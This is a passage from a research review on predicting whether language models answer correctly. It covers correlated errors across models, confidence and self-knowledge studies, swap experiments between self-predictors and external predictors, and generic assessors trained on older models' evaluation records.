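More accurate models made more similar errors in all the surveys that tested this directly, though the surveys measured different things. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA, their measure of similarity, rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty was not the main reason for the rise. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave matching wrong answers 5 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Having the same developer added 7 points on the Hugging Face data and 2 points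 on Helm.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, extend this to more recent models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the two groups were much closer in accuracy (71% and 65%), but the correlations were still 0.60 and 0.29.

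The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adjusted for the unequal error rates, this correlation implies that a small model's errors would predict a frontier model's errors with an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.78 for one of the three frontier models predicting another. When Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for how hard each pair was for the open models, the average correlation among six frontier models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. Strong models therefore fail together here for different reasons than those that make weak models fail.

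This matters a lot for cross-model assessors, because public records contain many small, old models and few leading ones. The insurance company has reason to hope its assessor will still work if it moves from one leading model to another, but less reason if it has graded only a small model's answers. The evidence is thin, though, because each frontier model, with 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, made only about 30 errors. Some of these may also be mistakes in the answer key, since several good judges will all reject a wrong label and the survey will count this as a shared error.

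The format of the questions affects these figures too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 79 graduate-level science questions to the same models with and without answer options. All the models failed on 10 of the questions without options, but on none with them. Guesses probably account for much of the difference. When two models know equally little, a lucky guess can make one right and the other wrong, and no assessor can predict this. Surveys of multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how much models struggle with the same questions.

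It would help a company to know that its next model will fail differently before it pays for any grades. Tieman and Markou looked for such a warning in ungraded text. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs whose responses compressed together less well tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was weak (an average partial correlation of −0.22, with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed), but it had the same sign on all ten.

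### General factors in benchmark scores

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and named them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Later work gives more emphasis to a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of leaderboard results in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also found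 that 77 models differed mainly in a weighted average of all their scores, and to a smaller extent in reasoning and programming.

Such results come from scores on whole benchmarks, so a strong general factor means that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. That helps an assessor set the level of its predictions for a new model, but not rank questions, because models with equal scores can still fail on different ones. For the same reason, these results don't show that models fail alike, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that they do.

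### What a model's confidence is about

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, examined whether a model's confidence contains information about that model in particular. They applied factor analysis to confidence as well as correctness on single questions. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer a question without some extra material, such as the encyclopaedia passage that contains the answer. The models replied yes or no before attempting the question. The six benchmarks covered facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code, with 421 to 1,000 questions each.

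Ordinary correlation is misleading for yes-or-no judgments because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose one model answers yes to 20% of the questions, and another answers yes to those and more, 80% in total. Their answers are compatible with the same ranking of the questions, yet their correlation is only 0.25. Tetrachoric correlation assumes that each answer reflects a hidden value on a continuous scale, with a yes when the value passes that model's threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden values. In this example it would be 1. In real data from 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 with the ordinary method and 0.78 with the tetrachoric one.

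On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, a single factor explained about 55% of the variance in the models' confidence and 68% of the variance in their correctness. Confidence on general knowledge and law questions also had a strong first factor, with a few smaller ones. So on factual questions the models rank the questions in much the same order and differ mainly in where they switch from yes to no. This is close to how the Rasch model describes correctness, with a threshold in place of an ability. For mathematics and code, the data violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

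A common factor does not rule out some self-knowledge, which Moran and Whiting looked for with a measure called pairwise calibration. It measures whether the more confident of two models on a question also tends to be the one that answers correctly. It is computed as a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, between differences in confidence and differences in correctness. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems.

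They compared these values with two artificial baselines. The first shuffles all the judgments and results independently to show what chance would produce, and the real values were slightly higher. The second keeps each model's judgment together with its result but shuffles the questions separately for each model. This preserves how well confidence tracks success within each model but removes any difficulty the models share. The second baseline gave clearly higher values than the real data on every benchmark except MathBench, a set of mathematics problems. Most of what confidence reveals about success therefore concerns difficulty that the models share.

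The small remainder came mostly from pairs of models with unequal accuracy. If the more accurate model also answers yes more often, then on questions of medium difficulty it tends to be the only one of the two that answers yes and succeeds. This makes τ positive even when both models rate difficulty identically. Among pairs with nearly equal accuracy, τ fell to about zero, again except on MathBench.

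### Easy agreement, and the exception in mathematics

Shared confidence would still be useful if it matched shared difficulty. Moran and Whiting scored each question on the main confidence factor and the main correctness factor, then correlated the two scores. They repeated this after removing questions on which the models were almost unanimous, keeping those where 10% to 90% of the models were right and 10% to 90% were confident. The correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.23 on SQuAD, from 0.43 to 0.08 on OmniMath, and from 0.21 to zero on MathBench.

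Some decline is inevitable, because cutting off both ends of two related scales weakens almost any correlation between them. The paper's abstract uses the word "collapse", which is too strong for the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the correlation fell by half, from 0.38 to 0.19. Still, models' confidence mainly separates trivial questions from hopeless ones. It is a poor guide to the questions in between, where the insurance company most needs to know which answers to check.

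On MathBench, an apparent exception, pairwise calibration persisted even between equally accurate models. The effect came from pairs that combined a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, with an ordinary one (median τ = 0.129). The other pairs showed no significant effect. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem to decide whether they could solve it.

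They exclude this from self-knowledge, which they define as an assessment made without attempting the task. The signal is good enough for a company to use, but it costs about as much as running the model, so it loses the main advantage of a prediction made in advance.

### One model's judgment against everyone's

The closest comparison to a test of a cross-model assessor used one or two models of middling accuracy and confidence per benchmark. Moran and Whiting asked each of these models the confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict whether its answer was correct. They compared this with the average of all the models' single judgments. The last column shows results for a simple classifier trained on graded answers. It counts features of the question and of the text the model wrote before its yes or no, such as the text's length and words like "maybe" and "wait".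 All figures are AUROC.

| Benchmark | Target model | Its own judgment | Average of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
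| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all models was the better predictor in six of the seven cases, and the seventh was nearly a tie. It is in effect a cross-model assessor that needs no training or grades, though it requires calling every model for each question. Its AUROC averages 0.68, which is higher than the 0.62 for the models' own judgments but still far from strong.

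The result doesn't show that models lack knowledge of their own abilities. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual quirks, while 20 answers from the same model repeat them, and the group includes models stronger than the target. A fairer test would compare the target's own judgment with that of one other model of similar strength.

A model can provide more than a yes or no. On law, Gemini Flash's stated confidence was slightly worse than chance, while the classifier reached 0.788, partly by using the text that preceded the stated confidence. Hidden states may contain still more information, including some specific to the model. Comparing them with another model's hidden states on the disagreement subset could reveal this model-specific information.

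## Swap experiments: does a model predict its own correctness better than another model does?

Surveys show that models often fail on the same questions, and Moran and Whiting found that the confidence of 20 models mostly follows a difficulty they share. A swap experiment tests whether an assessor misses anything by being a different model from the one whose errors it predicts, which can't be learned from a survey. Researchers keep the target model fixed and change which model does the predicting. Both predictors train on the same graded answers by the target and face the same test questions, but one starts from the target model itself and the other from a different model. If the target predicts its own correctness better, its internal workings contain information about its errors that another model can't get from the question. The literature calls this information privileged knowledge or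 privileged access, and a shared assessor would have to do without it.

The comparison has to run in both directions, because if Qwen predicts Qwen's errors better than Llama does, Qwen may simply be the better predictor. Two models give four results, and the fair measure is the average of the two self-prediction results minus the average of the two cross-prediction results. This subtraction cancels out any general advantage of one predictor and any difference in how easy the two targets are to predict.

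### Two large models predict each other

Xiao and colleagues ran this test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same width, so fine-tuning should affect them in similar ways. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Each model wrote out its answers in full, and a language model with the answer key graded them. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness and, separately, the other model's, using close to 10,000 graded questions each time. They tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions, first with the target model's answer hidden and then with it shown. The table gives each predictor's AUROC.

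| Target model | Answer shown | Qwen2.5-72B predicts | Llama3-70B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | No | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Yes | 0.875 | 0.788 |

With the answer shown, Qwen predicts both models better, and its lead is larger on Llama's answers than on its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. Their other tests fit this explanation. Gemma3-4B was 68.7% accurate at predicting whether its own answers were right, while the larger Gemma3-27B reached 83.1% on the same answers. When five small models judged themselves and one another without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. Its AUROC was lowest for itself (0.794, against 0.819 to 0.844 for the others), presumably because a model is inclined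 to accept its own mistakes on a second reading.

Hiding the answer removes most of this benefit of knowledge. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the two models are then about equally good at predicting either one's correctness, and they went on to train a single predictor on the answers of eight models. Their main evidence is accuracy, which is almost uninformative here because always predicting "correct" would score about 83.5% on Qwen and 78.3% on Llama. Qwen predicted its own correctness with 83.1% accuracy and Llama's with 78.2%, while Llama scored 82.8% on Qwen and 77.6% on itself. AUROC is more useful. Qwen's AUROC is 0.031 higher than Llama's when Qwen is the target, and the two are practically equal when Llama is. The average self-advantage is 0.012, which is consistent with the paper's heading that models have "little" self-knowledge, though "none" would be too strong.

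### How agreement can hide private information

The near-tie could also arise because the two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. In that case, anything inside Llama that predicts Llama's failures also predicts Qwen's. Each model could contain a lot of information about its own correctness, and the swap would still show little difference. Ashuach and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out this explanation.

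Ashuach and colleagues used three open models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotPotQA ask for facts, which the models had to recall without supporting documents. MATH and GSM1K contain math problems. For each question, the researchers recorded each model's hidden state at the last word-piece of the question, before any answer, at every fifth layer. They then trained linear probes, which multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability that the target model will answer correctly. A self-probe uses the target model's own hidden states, and an external probe uses another model's hidden states on the same question.

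The paper describes a hidden state h as two parts joined together:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds features of the question, such as its topic and the people it mentions, which any model that reads the question can represent. The private part holds information specific to one model, such as whether it has recalled the fact. If only the public part helps predict correctness, the model that represents questions best should provide the best probe for every target. If the private part also helps, each target's self-probe should predict its correctness best.

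On the full test sets, self-probes did not reliably beat the best external probe. Gemma's did so by about 0.02 AUROC on the factual datasets, but Llama's and Qwen's did not do so consistently, and no model's self-probes had an advantage in mathematics. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so its lead probably reflects better public information in its hidden states.

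However, pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the disagreement subset, the questions that only one model in a pair answered correctly, where one model's correctness can't stand in for the other's.

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and restricted only the test to this subset. If they had trained an external probe only on the subset, it could have learned to recognise the other model's successes and scored well by reversing every prediction, without any information about what the target can do.

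On the disagreement subset, the self-probe outperformed the cross-model probe for all three models on all three factual datasets, but it had no advantage in mathematics. The pattern was the same when a small neural network replaced the linear probe.

### What the 5% advantage amounts to

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect 1, not that it gains 5 points of AUROC. The three original models gained between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC in a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B as another source.

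The two figures imply the probes' scores. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, so the distance was 0.5, which puts the external probe at 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation for the other factual cases puts the external probes between 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-probes between 0.50 and 0.57. The external probes were therefore close to guessing on these questions, and the self-probes were only a little better.

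These figures are averages over layers, including early ones that contain little about the answer. At the best layer the gains were larger, between 0.03 and 0.08, though the self-probes stayed below 0.6. The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from the model's recall of a fact. Two models trained on different texts will have different gaps in memory, whereas much of what makes a math problem hard is visible in the problem itself. On GSM1K the external probes did better at most depths, but each disagreement subset has only 142 to 216 questions, so this may not mean much.

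Even for factual questions, most of the predictable part of a model's errors can be predicted without access to that model. Ashuach and colleagues stripped the questions down to names and nouns and trained new probes on the target's hidden states. The new probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotPotQA. A question about an obscure person is hard for most models, and an assessor can learn to predict this from the name alone.

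### Is the disagreement subset simply harder?

Models tend to disagree on borderline questions, where luck plays a larger part. Perhaps such questions change the hidden states in a way that favours self-probes, even if those states contain no private information about correctness. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, yet the external probes' performance fell more.

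This reply is weaker than it looks because the disagreement subset puts external probes at a disadvantage. An external probe is trained on data where the two models mostly agree, so it treats signs that the other model succeeded as signs that the target did too. On the disagreement subset, the other model's success means the target failed. An external probe could therefore score below 0.5, which would make a self-probe look good by comparison even if the self-probe were only guessing. This handicap can arise only if hidden states contain something specific to each model, so the gap between the probes is still evidence for private information, but it overstates how much the target's own states add. Comparing the self-probes with 0.5 is safer, and they exceeded it by between almost nothing and 0.07.

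The mathematics results are stronger evidence against the objection. The subset again consists of questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, and the external probes have the same disadvantage, but the self-advantage does not appear. If difficulty were the cause, we would still need to explain why it matters for factual questions but not for mathematics. A more direct check would compare the probes on equally borderline questions on which the models agree.

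### The same test in 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues used a disagreement subset before this debate began, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models at Anthropic to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. They recognized that such a model might be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. In the TriviaQA test set, A correctly answered 650 questions that B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong.

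Model A gave an average P(IK) of 46.3% on the questions that only it got right and 40.8% on those that only Model B got right. Model B gave 47.7% on the questions that only it got right and 40.9% on those that only Model A got right. Each model therefore gave higher estimates on its own successes, by 6 or 7 percentage points on average. The difference is real but small, given that one group contains only the model's successes and the other only its failures.

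Kadavath and colleagues then ran a full swap, in which each model learned to predict A's correctness and, separately, B's. Both models predicted A's correctness equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own correctness better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846). The researchers called these results mixed but encouraging.

Their results are closer to those of Xiao and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. For each swap where the papers report AUROC with the answer hidden, the table shows the average of the two directions.

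| Pair of models | Questions | Predicting itself | Predicting the other | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (12B each) | TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | MMLU | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.005 |

Kadavath and colleagues found a difference of 0.013 encouraging, while Xiao and colleagues considered a difference of 0.012 negligible. Differences this small can come from chance in training, and the same Qwen model appears in two of the pairs. But all four differences have the same sign, and together with the disagreement results they make a small self-advantage more likely than none.

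### Predicting what a model will do

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on introspection in language models, found a much larger self-advantage. It asked models to predict properties of their own hypothetical output, such as the second character of their response if they had to continue a given sentence. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, a stronger model fine-tuned on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o reached 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

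We can't assume that these numbers carry over to correctness. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do the task by self-simulation, internally computing the response it would give and then reading off the second character. That would be enough to predict such a property of the output, but whether the output is true depends on facts outside the model, as they point out. A model that always names the wrong city as a country's capital could predict its answer perfectly and still fail to predict that the answer is wrong.

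The advantage also did not hold for every kind of behaviour. When the task was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. Models also failed to predict properties of their longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, which would be hard to simulate in a single step.

Two studies from August 2026 tested more realistic behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from ordinary user prompts and tested which edits to the prompt removed them. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function does. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 responses. A predictor is given the original conversation and a proposed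 edit, and must predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on 23,944 such examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. On well over a thousand new examples per target, neither model predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models or better. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model's own predictions, and concluded that the predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

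Some evidence does support privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues mention an earlier study that found it with the same two models, in a narrower task where the only edit was to remove a planted hint. They are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a more varied task may need more data, because a predictor must learn how the target generally behaves before any private signal can help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models do, even when those models are stronger. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results on privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

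The usual definition of privileged access may be too loose for assessors, though. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter one, which requires a model's report about itself to be more reliable than any prediction an outsider could make with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's tasks, a linear probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the model processes them, performed as well as the model itself. The stricter definition matters to anyone paying for predictions, because a self-prediction has no practical value if it costs as much as an external one and is no more accurate.

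### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On topics absent from training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. No model in the study predicted another model's accuracy, so the study can't show whether self-prediction is better. The improvement could come entirely from difficulty that all the models share.

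The study is still relevant because the predictions followed the model's actual accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but followed output consistency on less familiar topics. Output consistency measures how far the model's probabilities concentrate on one answer option. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model therefore predicted success when it was sure of a wrong answer.

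Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record, and consistency tracking to a first-person view. If they are right, an external predictor should predict a model's correctness nearly as well as the model itself does on familiar topics, and less well on new ones. It would do worse only to the extent that models differ in which questions they are unsure about, and only a swap experiment can measure that difference. Ashuach and colleagues drew their test questions from the same datasets as their training questions, so their results may understate a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness on new topics.

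Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, included a swap for whole kinds of tasks. They asked 26 open models that process images how well they would do at tasks such as counting objects or reading text. Using these forecasts to pick the harder of two kinds of task gave the right answer in only 52% of cases, about the same as a coin toss. Using the average accuracy of other models gave it in 94%. That comparison favours the other models, because it uses their actual results, whereas the forecasts were made before any question was asked. Training the models on their own past results did not help much. They learned their overall level but still picked the harder of two unfamiliar kinds only 48 to 68% of the time. Models trained on another model's results did just as well.

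Private information did appear once the models began to answer. Kim and Moon averaged the probability that each model assigned to its own answers on five ungraded questions of each kind. These averages tracked a model's weaknesses relative to its peers better than the model's own forecasts did (partial correlations of 0.26 and 0.12). An assessor that reads only the question can't use this signal, but anyone who can see the target's answer probabilities could add it to a shared assessor without grading any answers.

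### How much a shared assessor gives up

Using another model instead of the target to predict correctness before the target answers lowers AUROC by about 0.01 on a mixed set of questions. The loss comes mainly from factual recall questions, with no sign of a loss in mathematics. Once the answer is available, the assessor's strength matters far more than self-knowledge. Replacing Llama with Qwen as the judge of Llama's answers raised AUROC by 0.087, several times more than self-knowledge adds in any correctness test on a full question set.

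An example shows why the average hides the loss. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80. Then both are right on 50 questions, both are wrong on 30, and each alone is right on 10. AUROC compares each of the first model's 60 successes with each of its 40 failures, which makes 2,400 pairs. In only 100 of these, about 4%, do the models disagree on both questions. A self-advantage of 0.03 on those pairs alone would raise the overall AUROC by about 0.001, too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. In another 800 pairs, the models disagree on one of the two questions. If the same advantage held there too, which is a guess, the overall AUROC would rise by about 0.011, close to what the swaps found. In the remaining 1,500 pairs, the models have the same result on both questions, so the second model's results can replace the first's with no loss.

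For the insurance company, a loss of 0.01 matters less than choosing a good assessor. The loss would matter more if customers' questions required the model to recall facts, such as a particular state's rules, and less if the prompt included the policy text. Even if the loss mattered more, the company could recover the private part only with access to the model's internal signals or answer probabilities.

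A shared assessor is a different model from the target and lacks the target's graded answers. These estimates cover only the first limitation, because in every swap of correctness predictors described here, the outsider had trained on thousands of the target's own graded answers. The results show that a different model can learn to predict the target's errors from the target's record, but not whether it could do so from other models' records.

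## Evaluation records: predicting a new model's success before it answers

In the swap experiments, every predictor learned from thousands of the target's own graded answers. A company that has just changed models has no graded answers from the new one, although it may be willing to pay for a hundred. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a hundred are enough when an assessor can also learn from older models' records. Both the models and the prompts in the test were new to the assessor. The results are dated, since all the models are obsolete and OpenAI withdrew the oldest in January 2024, but the study's design still fits the insurance company's problem better than most later work does.

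### From old records to a new model

The method starts from a table of past results, with a row for each language model, a column for each prompt, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. About 100 of the prompts form the reference set, and a model's results on them are its behavioural profile. An embedding model describes each prompt as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts that have similar meanings. A single classifier then learns from the table to predict whether a model will answer a prompt correctly, given the model's profile and the prompt's description.

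Training looks for the classifier settings φ that minimise

Σⱼ Σᵢ ℓ( h_φ(g(mⱼ), f(pᵢ)), zⱼᵢ )

Here g(mⱼ) is the profile of model j, f(pᵢ) is the description of prompt i, and h_φ is the classifier that turns the two into a probability of success. The actual result is zⱼᵢ, and the loss ℓ grows as the probability moves away from it. The sums run over all the training models and prompts. A single-model assessor has no profile and no sum over models.

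A new model only has to answer the reference prompts. Its results become its profile, which the classifier uses to estimate the model's probability of success on any prompt, including one that no model has answered. Traditional item response models can't make predictions for such prompts. Some routers also describe new models with this kind of profile.

The way the classifier combines its two inputs decides what the profile can do. Logistic regression, one of the methods in the study, adds them up:

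log-odds of success = a·g(m) + b·f(p) + c

For any one model, a·g(m) is the same number on every prompt, so, like ability in the Rasch model, it can't affect AUROC within that model. To let the profile change how prompts are ranked, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured how similar a new prompt is to each reference prompt and multiplied each similarity by the model's result on that reference prompt. If a model failed a reference question about contract law, the assessor can lower only that model's estimates for similar questions. They also tried XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and can find such combinations by itself.

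This only works if models that fail on one prompt also tend to fail on prompts with similar text. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite some earlier evidence for this from a study of four benchmarks. On one of them, prompts with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of success across models.

### Two collections of results

Pacchiardi and colleagues used two sets of evaluation records. The first came from HELM-Lite, a public benchmark collection from Stanford. They kept only the parts that were graded right or wrong and in which every model had received the same number of worked examples. They assembled the second, KindsOfReasoning, from existing datasets on logic, common sense, cause and effect, spatial reasoning, arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning, and ran OpenAI's models on it themselves.

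| | HELM-Lite | KindsOfReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4,285 | 37,529 |
| Training models | 18, from nine developers | 8 older OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5 |
| Models for choosing the setup | 4 | 2 |
| Test models | 4 from Anthropic, 4 from Meta | 4 versions of GPT-4 |

The test models were chosen to be as different as possible from the training models. No model from Anthropic or Meta appears in the HELM-Lite training data. In KindsOfReasoning, the assessor has to predict GPT-4's errors from only the records of weaker models, as a company often must when it upgrades.

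The weak point of the design is its small number of models. A profile has 100 entries, but the classifier is trained on only 18 different profiles in one collection and 8 in the other. With so few, it can learn to identify each training model from a handful of its results, which doesn't help it predict a new model's success. Training on hundreds of models would test the profile more fairly.

### What a hundred grades add

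The paper compares the generic assessor with methods that each lack one of its sources of information. The table shows how many graded answers from the new model each method needs when the test prompts are of familiar kinds.

| Method | Uses older models' records | Graded answers from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model assessor | No | 3,000 (HELM-Lite) or 26,270 (KindsOfReasoning) |
| Generic assessor | Yes | 100 |
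| "All train data" | Yes | 0 |
| "Reference only" | No | 100 |

"All train data" is a prompt-only assessor trained on the older models' results as if they all came from one model. If it did as well as the generic assessor, the new model's hundred grades would be unnecessary. "Reference only" is a tiny single-model assessor trained only on those hundred results. If it matched the generic assessor, there would be no need for the older models' records.

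Neither was the case on familiar kinds of prompts. The generic assessor beat or roughly matched both methods almost every time. The single-model assessor always did better than the generic one, but the gap was generally small. AUROC is calculated here for one test model at a time, so the assessor could not gain by giving higher probabilities to stronger models. Where the generic assessor beat "all train data", the profile must have improved the order of the prompts. The models therefore differed in which prompts were hard for them, and a hundred results revealed some of that difference.

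The method saves less grading than the table suggests. When Pacchiardi and colleagues trained single-model assessors on 3,000 KindsOfReasoning prompts instead of all 21,016 in the training set, AUROC hardly changed, except when they tested on arithmetic. A fair comparison is therefore between 100 grades and about 3,000, or perhaps fewer than 3,000, since they tried no smaller number apart from the reference set itself.

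The study measured only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. This is a serious gap, because a new model's first grades should help most with setting the level of the predictions. The insurance company could use the same hundred grades to fit a correction, but the study didn't test this.

A random split of many datasets also makes prediction easier than it would be for most users. Suppose half the prompts come from a dataset on which a model is right 90% of the time, and half from one on which it is right 50% of the time. An assessor can reach an AUROC of 0.74 just by identifying the dataset and giving every prompt in it the same probability. Arithmetic makes up 40% of KindsOfReasoning, and arithmetic problems are easy to recognise. The company's questions all come from one source, so identifying the source would help much less.

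### When the kind of prompt changes

To test unfamiliar kinds of prompts, Pacchiardi and colleagues left whole groups of datasets out of training: four groups in KindsOfReasoning, one at a time, and three in HELM-Lite. All the methods generally did worse, and none was consistently best. The generic assessor did worse than "all train data", "reference only" or both on four of the seven groups. These were causal reasoning and a mixed group of logical and spatial tasks in KindsOfReasoning, and mathematics and a mixed group of common-sense, medical and general exam questions in HELM-Lite. Every method did poorly on most of these four groups, so outperforming the generic assessor there meant little.

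Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that the generic assessor overfit to the kinds of prompts it was trained on. They chose the combination of classifier, prompt description and reference set that did best on prompts of those same kinds, which favors overfitting. They suggest choosing the combination in future by its results on a different kind of prompt.

Single-model assessors also did badly, even with thousands of the target model's own graded answers. On some groups they did worse than "reference only", which learned from a hundred of the same model's answers. Most of the failure therefore happened because the assessors had not learned, for any model, what makes an unfamiliar kind of prompt hard, rather than because models shared one assessor.

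The poor results are weak evidence for the abstract's suggestion "that the inherent predictability of LLMs is low". The prompt descriptions came from embeddings, which capture what a text is about, but two questions about the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty. The relation between topic and difficulty in one set of exams also need not hold in another. The body of the paper is more careful and acknowledges that better descriptions might help. The data showed signs of this. On familiar prompts, OpenAI's large embeddings gave the best results more often than the alternatives, but on unfamiliar kinds of prompt they often did worse than simple averages of word vectors.

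### Which hundred prompts

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six methods for choosing the reference prompts, applying two approaches to three kinds of data. One approach grouped similar prompts into clusters and took the one nearest the centre of each. The other used factor analysis to find prompts strongly tied to some underlying dimension. The data were the prompts' embeddings, records of which models had answered each prompt correctly, and difficulties estimated with item response theory.

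None of the selection methods was reliably better than picking reference prompts at random. Selected and random sets often did about equally well, and when they differed, each was better about half the time. The differences were sometimes large, though. When arithmetic was left out of training, some random sets gave an AUROC below 0.4, which means the assessor tended to rate arithmetic problems the model got wrong as more likely to succeed than ones it got right.

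There is nothing special about 100 reference prompts either. In a check with one selection method and one classifier, results on familiar prompts usually peaked at around 30 reference prompts. Results on unfamiliar kinds of prompts showed no clear trend with the number of reference prompts, so more grades would not have fixed the failures described above. This is convenient for the insurance company, which can draw a random sample from the past questions it has already graded, keep the correct answers on file, and put the same sample to every new model.

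### How many answers a user could accept

A company can't tell from an AUROC how much work it could hand to the model. PredictaBoard, the benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, measures this with an accuracy-rejection curve. The curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining prompts as the assessor rejects more of them, starting with those it scores lowest.

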